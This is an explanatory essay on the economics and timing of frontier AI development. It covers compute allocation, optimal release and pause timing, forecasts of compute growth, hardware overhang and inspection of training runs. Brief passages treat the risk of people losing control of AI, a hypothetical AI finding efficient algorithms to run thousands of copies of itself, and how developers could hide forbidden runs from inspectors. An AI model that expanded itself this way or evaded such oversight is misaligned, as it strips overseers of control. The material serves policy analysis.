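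Distillation works only once a stronger model is available, and that model's owner can restrict access or hide its reasoning. It is also slow enough that if a follower takes three months to catch up with a model, the original has already lost half its market share by then. The follower can still make money by charging less, but it will rarely earn as much as the original did at its peak.

### Can a fixed budget catch up?

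Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much every year. Both benefit from the same progress in chips and methods. The measure of quality is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With training compute C, they assume

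loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute shrinks the first term but can never bring the loss below 1.7. As the leader approaches that floor, it gains less and less from extra spending, while the small developer continues to improve. Their formula gives these results:

| Years from the start | Leader's spending on a run | Difference in loss | Small developer's delay in matching the leader's compute |
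|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The difference in loss between the small developer and the leader peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, but the number of years by which the small developer trails grows. After ten years, the small developer has only as much effective compute as the leader had nearly five years earlier. Whether it has caught up depends on how much customers care about the remaining difference in loss.

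The data that Gundlach and colleagues collected give mixed support. On a test of general knowledge, models that are cheap to run have come much closer to the best models, but such models may have been very expensive to train. When the researchers used models of a fixed size as a rough stand-in for fixed training budgets, the gap with the best models stayed the same or grew, though they consider these data inconclusive.

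The calculation also assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally, but the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that they help large runs more. If methods improved only twofold a year for the small developer, instead of the 2.8-fold that Gundlach and colleagues assume for both developers, the difference in loss after ten years would be 0.16 rather than 0.09.

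Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not hold for models that learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Such models aren't limited to imitating human text, so the leading developer may not be close to a limit on how much its models can improve. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training.

In practice, a developer's lead shrinks, but slowly compared with the life of a single version. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release puts a developer ahead, its lead in capability falls by about a third in six months and by 60% in a year. They found no measurable decline in the extra revenue from the release over that year, although the estimate is imprecise. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even though each of its versions was soon out of date.

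Between early 2024 and May 2026, the best models that anyone can download went from about nine months behind the frontier to between four and five months behind. This shows that followers can catch up, but not that they can do so on a fixed budget, because several of the companies that make these models have been spending more each year.

A small difference in quality can also matter a great deal on long tasks. If one model completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and another 98%, the first finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second only 13%. A developer with a fixed budget is therefore likely to catch up much sooner in translation than in long programming tasks.

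## Serving a system now or training the next one

A developer that releases a model has to run it for customers, which takes chips that could otherwise train the next model or test new methods. When the developer decides when to release a model, and to how many people, it is therefore also deciding how to divide its compute.

Anthropic described this division in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which it made public in October 2026. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the company as calling its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But the company warns investors that its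 leased infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change.

### Who gets the chips

Gan collected several figures for how developers divide their spending on compute:

| Developer and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | research and development |
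| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | everything except paying customers |

The last two rows include free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so they overstate spending on research. Even so, both companies spent about half or more of their compute budgets on something other than serving paying customers.

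They did this while short of capacity. In February 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, and the company released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan. That April, he told users to expect delayed releases and slow service. Anthropic states in its prospectus that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), even the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to invest in 2026 was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

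Gan infers that Anthropic values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn from customers. That seems likely, since the company could have sold more by doing less research. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, has instead shifted some of its compute toward earning revenue from customers. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month for access to SpaceX's data centers.

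### When an early release speeds up the next model

Serving customers takes chips away from the next project, but it also earns money for more chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If paying customers used at most 27% of that compute, as they did over the first half of the year, each dollar of compute spent serving them brought in more than $7.

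The money helps the next project only if it turns into chips soon enough. Suppose the project would take W months with all of the developer's chips. The developer instead sets aside a fraction s of them for customers. Each of those chips earns enough to rent m others, which arrive after a delay of L months. By month W, the project has lost sW months of work and gained sm(W − L), so the early release speeds it up when

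L < W × (1 − 1/m)

The fraction s cancels out. It affects how much time the developer gains or loses, but not which of the two happens.

For serving customers to shorten a six-month project when m = 2, the new rented chips have to arrive within three months. If 40% of the original chips serve customers and the new chips arrive immediately, the project takes 4.3 months instead of six. If the new chips arrive after six months, it takes 7.7 months, and if they never arrive, it takes 10. Income from the service can't speed up a project that would be over before the new chips arrived, however profitable the service is.

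When compute is scarce, an early release tends to slow the next model and help the one after it. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had ordered a large amount of new capacity from Google and Broadcom, both to serve customers and to develop its leading models. It expected the first of this capacity in 2027, at least nine months later. Even if Anthropic could spend half of its revenue from serving on new chips, a nine-month wait for them would mean that an early release sped up only projects that would otherwise take more than a year.

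A lack of money probably did not hold Anthropic back at that stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, although it will need much of that for chips it has already ordered. By contrast, a smaller developer that can rent a few hundred chips at short notice can turn its revenue into compute within weeks.

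A developer can avoid the delay by ordering chips before it has earned the money for them, then paying with customer revenue as they arrive. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments of this kind at $542 billion to $567 billion. But as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), customers can leave at any time, and Anthropic would still be bound by its commitments.

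Users also find faults and uses that a developer's own tests miss. A limited release can provide much of this feedback with few chips, so the need for feedback is a better reason to release early than to serve everyone who wants to pay.

### The most profitable amount of training

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, consider how much a company should spend on training if it wants to earn the most from selling the finished model. In their model, a company with no competitors chooses the number of parameters n, the amount of training text d, and the amount of text t that it processes for customers. Text comes in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. The company's profit is

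profit = p × t − (6nd + 2nt)/E

where p is the price per token and E is how many operations a dollar buys. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and serving takes about two. A company has therefore used as much compute on serving a model as on training it once t reaches 3d. For Arcee's Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens, that point comes at 51 trillion.

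A larger model can sell for a higher price, but it costs more both to train and to serve. The price follows

p = ω × f(q) − δ × t

where q is the model's quality, and ω and δ are constants. The price falls as the company sells more. Quality depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, so the company should increase both together.

The function f describes how much more customers will pay for better quality, and the parameter γ sets its shape. At γ = −1, the amount rises in proportion to quality. At γ = 0, it rises with the logarithm of quality, so each further improvement adds less. Hao and Merrill use γ = 0 as their default but are very unsure of it.

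They prove that the most profitable training budget grows no faster than E^((1 − αγ)/(1 + αγ)), where E is the amount of computation a dollar buys and α, about 0.3, measures how quickly quality rises with size. At γ = 0, if a dollar buys twice as much computation, the company should at most double its training budget, which gives it four times as much computation. At γ = −1, the limit is about 3.6 times the budget. This supports Amodei's argument that developers respond to cheaper training by spending more.

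A company that has run out of data has no use for a larger training run. If quality depends equally on data and parameters, its best training budget is proportional to D²/E, where D is the available data and E is the amount of compute a dollar buys. Better chips let the company do the same run for less money.

To compare the model with reality, Hao and Merrill assume that price-performance improves 1.37-fold a year and methods threefold. They give these upper limits on how fast training budgets can profitably grow:

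| Hardware | Limit at γ = −1 | Limit at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving | 7.6-fold a year | 4.1-fold a year |
| Stops improving | 4.7-fold a year | 3-fold a year |

They compare these limits with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year, and conclude that this growth is too fast at γ = 0. If hardware stalls, it is too fast in both cases.

However, the fivefold figure measures operations, while the limits apply to dollars. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute each year, fivefold growth in compute requires budgets to grow only about 3.6-fold, which is below the 4.1-fold limit. The conclusion about stalled hardware is better supported. Without better chips, a developer would have to increase its budget fivefold to keep its compute growing fivefold, which would exceed both limits. Budget growth of 3.6-fold would exceed only the stricter one.

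Staying below a limit doesn't show that spending is profitable either, because the limits are loose, especially at γ = 0. The formula for other values of γ allows only about 1.4-fold growth when γ is very close to 0, so a tiny change in customers' tastes, moving from γ = 0, would cut the limit by two thirds.

The model also leaves out competition and dates. It is more useful for deciding how big a training run should be than when to release the result.

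### Safety research as a third use

Gan adds safety research to the division in a model where a regulator decides how one developer splits its compute among serving customers, capability research (which makes models stronger), and safety research (which makes them less dangerous). The regulator wants to minimize the risk that people permanently lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers give up and how late any new capability can arrive.

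Capability research proceeds at the pace

pace = φ × (xK)^½

where K is all the developer's compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ grows as AI gets better at doing the research itself. Because of the square root, half as much compute gives about 71% of the pace.

The baseline scenario begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months. At the start, half of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers.

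In this scenario, halving the share of compute for capability research delays the finish by only 4.1 months, because the slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. Without growth in compute, the same cut would delay it by 7.5 months. A developer that moved ten percentage points of its compute from research to customers would finish about 1.3 months later. The calculation with W and L, which treats all chips as equally productive, therefore overstates how much serving customers slows research.

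A delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will free up when it ends. Gan finds that extra compute for safety should come from the customers' share if customers could use nearly all of those chips, but that some of it should come from capability research if they could use only a few.

Extra safety work should come early, partly because a fixed share of compute becomes more valuable to customers over time. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of the compute, so it doubles every 12 months, or about 5.8% a month. A small discount for later benefits lowers the rate to 5.5%. This rate applies to a fixed share of a growing stock of compute, not to a single chip. If models stayed the same, one chip's contribution would lose about 6% of its value each month, but in the scenario better models roughly offset this loss.

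The best plan that leaves capability research unchanged devotes more than a third of all compute to safety at first, then returns to 5% halfway through the 18 months. It cuts the risk of losing control from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower, without postponing any capability. Customers receive 11.5% less service over the full period.

These percentages rest on assumptions, so they are not evidence that safety research works this well. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts.

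The model's answer depends on those assumptions. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, slowing capability research would by itself raise the risk, because people would spend longer exposed to dangerous systems while learning little about how to control them. The answer also depends on how compute is currently divided. Once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, the compute for extra safety work should come partly from that share, regardless of what customers could use later. Anthropic's 73% is above that level, though not all of it is research.

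### Waiting to make a system safer

In February 2023, Altman argued in OpenAI's statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* that releasing a series of steadily stronger models would give people and governments time to adapt, and would let OpenAI learn from its mistakes while they were still small. He added that OpenAI would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly AI that can do most intellectual work), and might change its policy if the dangers of release outweighed the benefits.

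This is a safety argument for early release, but each release also earns money and attracts investment for training a stronger model, which may shorten the time that early release was meant to give people.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers how long to wait before launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He argues that waiting is also dangerous for them, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

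He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life, provided the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97%.

If safety research reduces the danger over time, the best wait in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

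Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. As in the astronomers' calculation of 1999, the best time comes when further waiting costs as much as it saves. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
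|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A high risk justifies a long wait mainly when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If progress is fast, the wait can be short, and if there is almost none, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

These waits depend heavily on how much longer people would live. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait would be 8 months if a successful launch gave people 1,400 years, but nearly 11 years if it gave them 60.

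The person-affecting premise matters even more. In the column where risk falls by 10% a year, launches that follow a wait go ahead with a 19% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who also counts the people who might live in future centuries has reason to wait much longer, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would prevent only a small share of them. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on that view, but his current paper leaves it for later work. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban and regard disaster as almost certain. Even by Bostrom's formula, a 99% risk that falls by 10% a year would justify a wait of nearly 16 years.

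Even people who care only about their own lives may dislike the gamble. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. In his calculations, accounting for this risk aversion makes the best wait longer, but not drastically.

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's analysis, the best time to pause is after AGI exists but before its full release. He expects safety research to advance very quickly for some weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, and then slow down. The best plan is therefore often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If tests during the pause show how dangerous the system is, the developer should use the results to decide when to launch.

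This conflicts with Gan's advice to do most of the safety work early. Gan and Bostrom disagree because they make different assumptions about when safety research is most productive. Gan assumes it is equally productive throughout, and finds that early work loses its advantage only if productivity grows by more than 5.5% a month, with the threshold higher in practice. Bostrom expects productivity to jump suddenly once researchers have the finished system, and that jump could be large enough to remove the advantage. Neither paper has data to settle the disagreement.

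Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later ones, move development to less careful groups, or become permanent. Chips and methods might also keep improving during the pause, making progress more abrupt afterwards. He thinks it is less risky for the leading developer to pause alone and use up its lead, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, which may be too short for the pauses his model recommends.

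Developers already make small delays of this kind. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has postponed releases and limited access to new models so that its safety measures could keep up. As for a longer pause, the company said in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow development, as Buntz reports in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

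## What timing implies for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters who try to predict when a future AI system will be built often estimate how much compute it would need, then ask when some developer will pay for that much. Their answer depends on the same growth rates as the choice between starting a project now and waiting.

### When a result becomes affordable

Suppose a result would cost C today and a group can spend B on it. If the cost falls at rate g and the budget grows at rate g_I, then after t years the result costs C × e^(−gt) and the group can spend B × e^(g_I × t). The two amounts meet after

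t = ln(C/B)/(g + g_I)

years. Take a result that costs 100 times a group's budget, with g = 1.4, the combined 2025 rate for chips and methods. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6. A group whose budget doubles every year (g_I = 0.7) can afford the result after 4.6/2.1, or about 2.2 years. A group with a fixed budget has to wait 4.6/1.4, or about 3.3 years.

The table applies the formula to a result that would cost $100 billion today:

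| Group | Budget today | Growth of budget | Years until it can pay | Price at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | $10 billion | doubles every year | 1.1 | $21.5 billion |
| Smaller company | $1 billion | doubles every year | 2.2 | $4.6 billion |
| Smaller company | $1 billion | none | 3.3 | $1 billion |
| University group | $100,000 | none | 9.9 | $100,000 |

The group willing to spend the most will get the result first, while it is still very expensive. A forecaster who assumed that it had to become cheap first would predict a date years too late. The date depends on how much a group will risk on one project, which may be far less than it owns. If the leading company in the table would risk only $1 billion, the first success would come a little over a year later. Training time and any wait for hardware would delay the result beyond these dates.

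The formula also shows how much a mistake about C matters. If the result needs ten times as much compute as the forecaster thought, it arrives 1.1 years later for a group whose budget doubles every year and 1.6 years later for one with a fixed budget. When costs fall more slowly, the same mistake delays the result much longer.

### The 2018 debate about "AI and Compute"

In May 2018, OpenAI reported in "AI and Compute" that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold a year. *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 blog post, describes how two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford responded.

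Ryan Carey pointed out that the compute a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than that. Most of the growth therefore came from spending, which even Google or Amazon could not keep increasing at that pace for more than a few years. Ben Garfinkel was more pessimistic, arguing that if recent progress had taken such huge increases in compute, each further increase would probably achieve less than people had assumed. In terms of the formula, Carey doubted that g_I would stay so high, and Garfinkel thought that C was larger than it had seemed.

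One milestone in the debate was the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years. Another was the compute to run one for 300 years, roughly the time a person would need to play as many games of Go as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played in training. The blog post's author preferred low estimates of the brain's computing power, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the top of that range, 18 years takes about 10²⁵ operations. The author expected developers to pass both milestones within about two years if the trend continued.

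The brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. While compute grew elevenfold a year, that difference shifted the forecast by just under three years. If spending stopped growing and costs halved every four years, as the post assumed they would, it would shift the forecast by 40 years. So the forecast depended far more on whether budgets would keep growing than on which brain estimate was right.

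Carey was right that the pace would slow. By 2022, the compute in the largest runs was doubling about every six months. But he also thought companies might hold their research budgets roughly constant, and they increased them instead. The post described a project of $2 billion to $3 billion as feasible but significant for Google. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. Grok 3, from 2025, took nearly five times as much compute as the 300-year milestone requires at 10¹⁶ operations per second. Developers passed the milestone later than the old trend implied, but decades earlier than falling costs alone would have allowed.

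Garfinkel's argument is harder to judge, because nobody can measure how much compute human-level AI needs until somebody builds it. One commenter on the post still concluded from it that people who had extrapolated from visible progress, without knowing how fast the compute behind it was growing, should have moved their forecasts later.

### If compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. It uses time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

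In their theory, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and the efficiency of methods A, and methods improve through experiments that use compute E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant β is positive, so improvements get harder to find as methods get better. A can then keep growing at a steady rate only if E does too. Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates over those years, and Whitfill and colleagues derive from this that the two rates are proportional. If the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon.

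Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. When they plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales, both families gave nearly straight lines with similar slopes, though the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

OpenAI's projection of its spending implies that its compute will grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With that projection as an input, the forecast date for a model that completes month-long tasks half the time is 2033 instead of 2029. For a model that completes them 80% of the time, the date is seven years later than the simple trend gives.

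A slowdown delays harder goals more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A goal that is one doubling away in 2028 arrives 7 months late, and one that is six doublings away arrives three and a half years late.

The forecast's weak point is its assumption that better methods come only from more experimental compute. If AI systems can find better methods without more compute, progress could continue through a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had been doubling roughly every month. This figure doesn't measure what the researchers discover with the agents, but it makes the assumption less safe than it was in 2025.

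### When runs stop getting longer

Growth in training compute should slow when training runs stop getting longer. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of that growth since 2018. If Epoch AI's trend continues, the largest runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, give or take about two years, and developers will then have little reason to lengthen them.

Timing has a moderate effect on forecasts. The computing capacity of the world's largest data center has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, and training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. If the largest run always used the whole of the largest site, its training compute would grow 4.6-fold a year at these rates, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow only 3.3-fold a year and would take nearly four years, instead of three, to grow a hundredfold.

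Developers could make up for this by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several sites. The change will probably be gradual, because a run somewhat longer than the limit loses little. Chip sales and data center capacity don't show how long training runs last, and few developers publish that information, so forecasters may not notice that runs have stopped getting longer until well after it happens.

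### When hardware takes longer to arrive

The other predicted slowdown concerns a developer's whole stock of compute. In 2025, OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth, and Epoch AI assumed that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. But larger projects have longer lead times. Adding a year for every tenfold increase in the stock moves Epoch AI's projection for the trillion-dollar cluster to about 2035.

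The delay reaches five years because investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so each late delivery postpones the following order. By that rule alone, the last order should take only 1.8 years longer to arrive than the first, since growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps. If OpenAI could place every order on its old schedule, it would have the cluster in about 2032. The projection therefore depends at least as much on cautious investors as on slow construction.

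Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to slow later than growth in the total stock of compute. In 2025, it thought developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

### What the figures from late 2026 show

The world's AI compute is growing more slowly than it was. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The total capacity of all AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year covered by a November estimate, compared with an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in an Epoch AI estimate from the previous January.

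This only weakly supports the lead-time projection. Most of the drop came right after 2023, when the first rush of demand for ChatGPT coincided with Nvidia's new H100 chips, so longer lead times probably didn't cause it. The data since 2024 suggest a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

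The leading developers don't appear to have slowed down. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, it estimated that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, both well above the 2.2-fold in the projection. If OpenAI's stock of compute also grew threefold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in 2029, before allowing for lead times. Epoch AI also thinks that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, much of the hardware that arrived in 2026 was ordered at least a year earlier, so a slowdown in large new projects would not show up yet.

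A leading developer's compute can't grow faster than the world's total forever. If the developer's compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, its share rises by about half every year. Starting from 10%, it would be using every AI chip in the world within about five years. Before then, either the developer's growth has to slow down or chip production has to speed up.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects no data center to have much more until the second half of 2027. It then expects two sites more than three times as large, one in Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, to open within about two months of each other. Even so, the largest data center at the start of 2028 would have about 30% less capacity than the trend in past records implies.

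Hyperion is now due earlier than the lead-time argument assumed. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta to finish it in late 2029 or 2030. The more recent projection is around the beginning of 2028, about three years after construction started.

On this evidence, forecasters should not assume either a sharp slowdown before 2028 or continued fourfold growth in a leading developer's compute into the 2030s.

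### Hardware overhang

Governments or developers could also slow AI on purpose. A common objection is that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so progress would be sudden once it ended. People call this problem hardware overhang. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. Without an overhang, the first powerful system would initially be very expensive to run and therefore rare.

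Suppose governments halt all progress in AI for five years and then lift the ban completely. The table uses the 2025 rates for chips and methods and shows how much effective compute a developer could put into a training run afterwards, compared with before:

| What continues during the halt | Effective compute afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | the same |
| Chips improve | 4.5 times as much |
| Chips improve and budgets double every year | 140 times |
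| Chips and methods improve | 1,100 times |
| Chips and methods improve and budgets double every year | 35,000 times |

The halt doesn't make AI more advanced than it would otherwise have been, since developers would have reached the level in the last row gradually without it. The worry is that safety researchers and the public would have much less time to adjust to each new level. The largest jumps are also the least likely, because methods would improve slowly if nobody could try them at scale, and investors would have little reason to double the budgets of companies that could not release anything new.

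A halt can also change who gets a result first. If chips and methods both kept improving, the cost of a given result would fall about 16-fold in two years, and many more groups could afford it when the halt ended. If only chips improved, the cost would fall by less than half.

### Has it happened with other technologies?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something outside a technology stopped its progress while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. The search found none.

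The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get those engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they stalled again before quite returning to the old trend. Optical cables did catch up with their trend after a pause, but that pause was technical, because the next generation needed three changes to work at once.

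The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry improved a great deal in those years, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper when the ban ended. The author found no good data on production costs.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Restrictions are seldom lifted completely. In 1974, for example, scientists agreed to stop all experiments with recombinant DNA, and they resumed them the following year under strict rules. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not come back. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, that input will improve more slowly during the ban. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major market for graphics processors and the only one for Google's AI chips.

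The search is weaker evidence than its one-word answer suggests, because external pauses of any kind are rare and so there were few cases in which overhang could have appeared. A commenter on the AI Impacts post also objected that most technologies improve mainly through research on the technology itself, which a ban stops, while AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

The argument about demand has also changed since AI Impacts made it in 2023. A halt on training new models would still let companies sell access to existing ones, and that business now pays for a large part of the chips. Manufacturers would lose some orders but still have good reason to develop better hardware. A halt that also limited the production of advanced chips would shrink the overhang directly, and would probably be easier to check than a ban on research into methods. However, it would also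 deprive customers of existing models of the extra capacity.

### Is it safer to hurry?

Some people, including Altman in 2023, have used overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly. They argue that if the best systems always need a large part of the world's computing hardware, nobody can suddenly run thousands of them.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reason for racing ahead. They argue that an AI that at first needs a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to find much more efficient algorithms, and that thousands of copies could follow soon after. Training also creates an overhang, since a developer that finishes training a model can use the same chips to run it.

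The compute used in the 33-day main training run of Arcee's Trinity Large, for example, would be enough to process 51 trillion tokens for users. At the same efficiency, the same chips could run about 360,000 copies of the model, each producing 50 tokens a second. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, they could run 36,000 copies.

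Yudkowsky and Soares rightly add that Altman undermined his own argument by rushing to build far more computing hardware. Even when chips are busy serving today's models, their owner can switch them to a much stronger model as soon as it has one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million copies of a frontier model working at once. Something close to an overhang in AI Impacts' sense therefore already exists without a pause. Hurrying does not remove it, though a pause would add to it if chip production continued.

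### Short runs and inspection

Anyone who wanted to enforce a pause would have to find forbidden training runs before they finished, since a developer can easily copy or hide a completed model. The length of a run therefore determines how long inspectors have to find it.

Suppose inspectors visit every large data center once every six months, and a developer starts a forbidden run without knowing when they will come. A run of 8.6 months always overlaps with at least one visit. A 54-day run like Meta's for Llama 3.1 has about a 30% chance of overlapping with one, and a 33-day run like Arcee's about 18%. If the developer knows the schedule, it can fit either of the shorter runs between visits. To be sure of catching a 33-day run in progress, inspectors would have to come at least every 33 days.

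Several of the incentives in the timing calculation favor short training runs, which are harder for inspectors to detect. Faster progress in methods shortens the best run, and a developer that rents its chips, or has other work for them, does best to train late and briefly. A developer could also stop a run before an inspection and resume it from a saved copy afterwards, so inspectors would need records of the chips' past activity as well as a check of what they were doing that day.

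But a shorter run needs more chips. Meta could have done the same calculation with about 3,400 H100s instead of 16,384 if it had run them for 8.6 months. A developer that shortens its run to avoid inspectors therefore needs a much larger cluster, which uses more electricity and is harder to hide.
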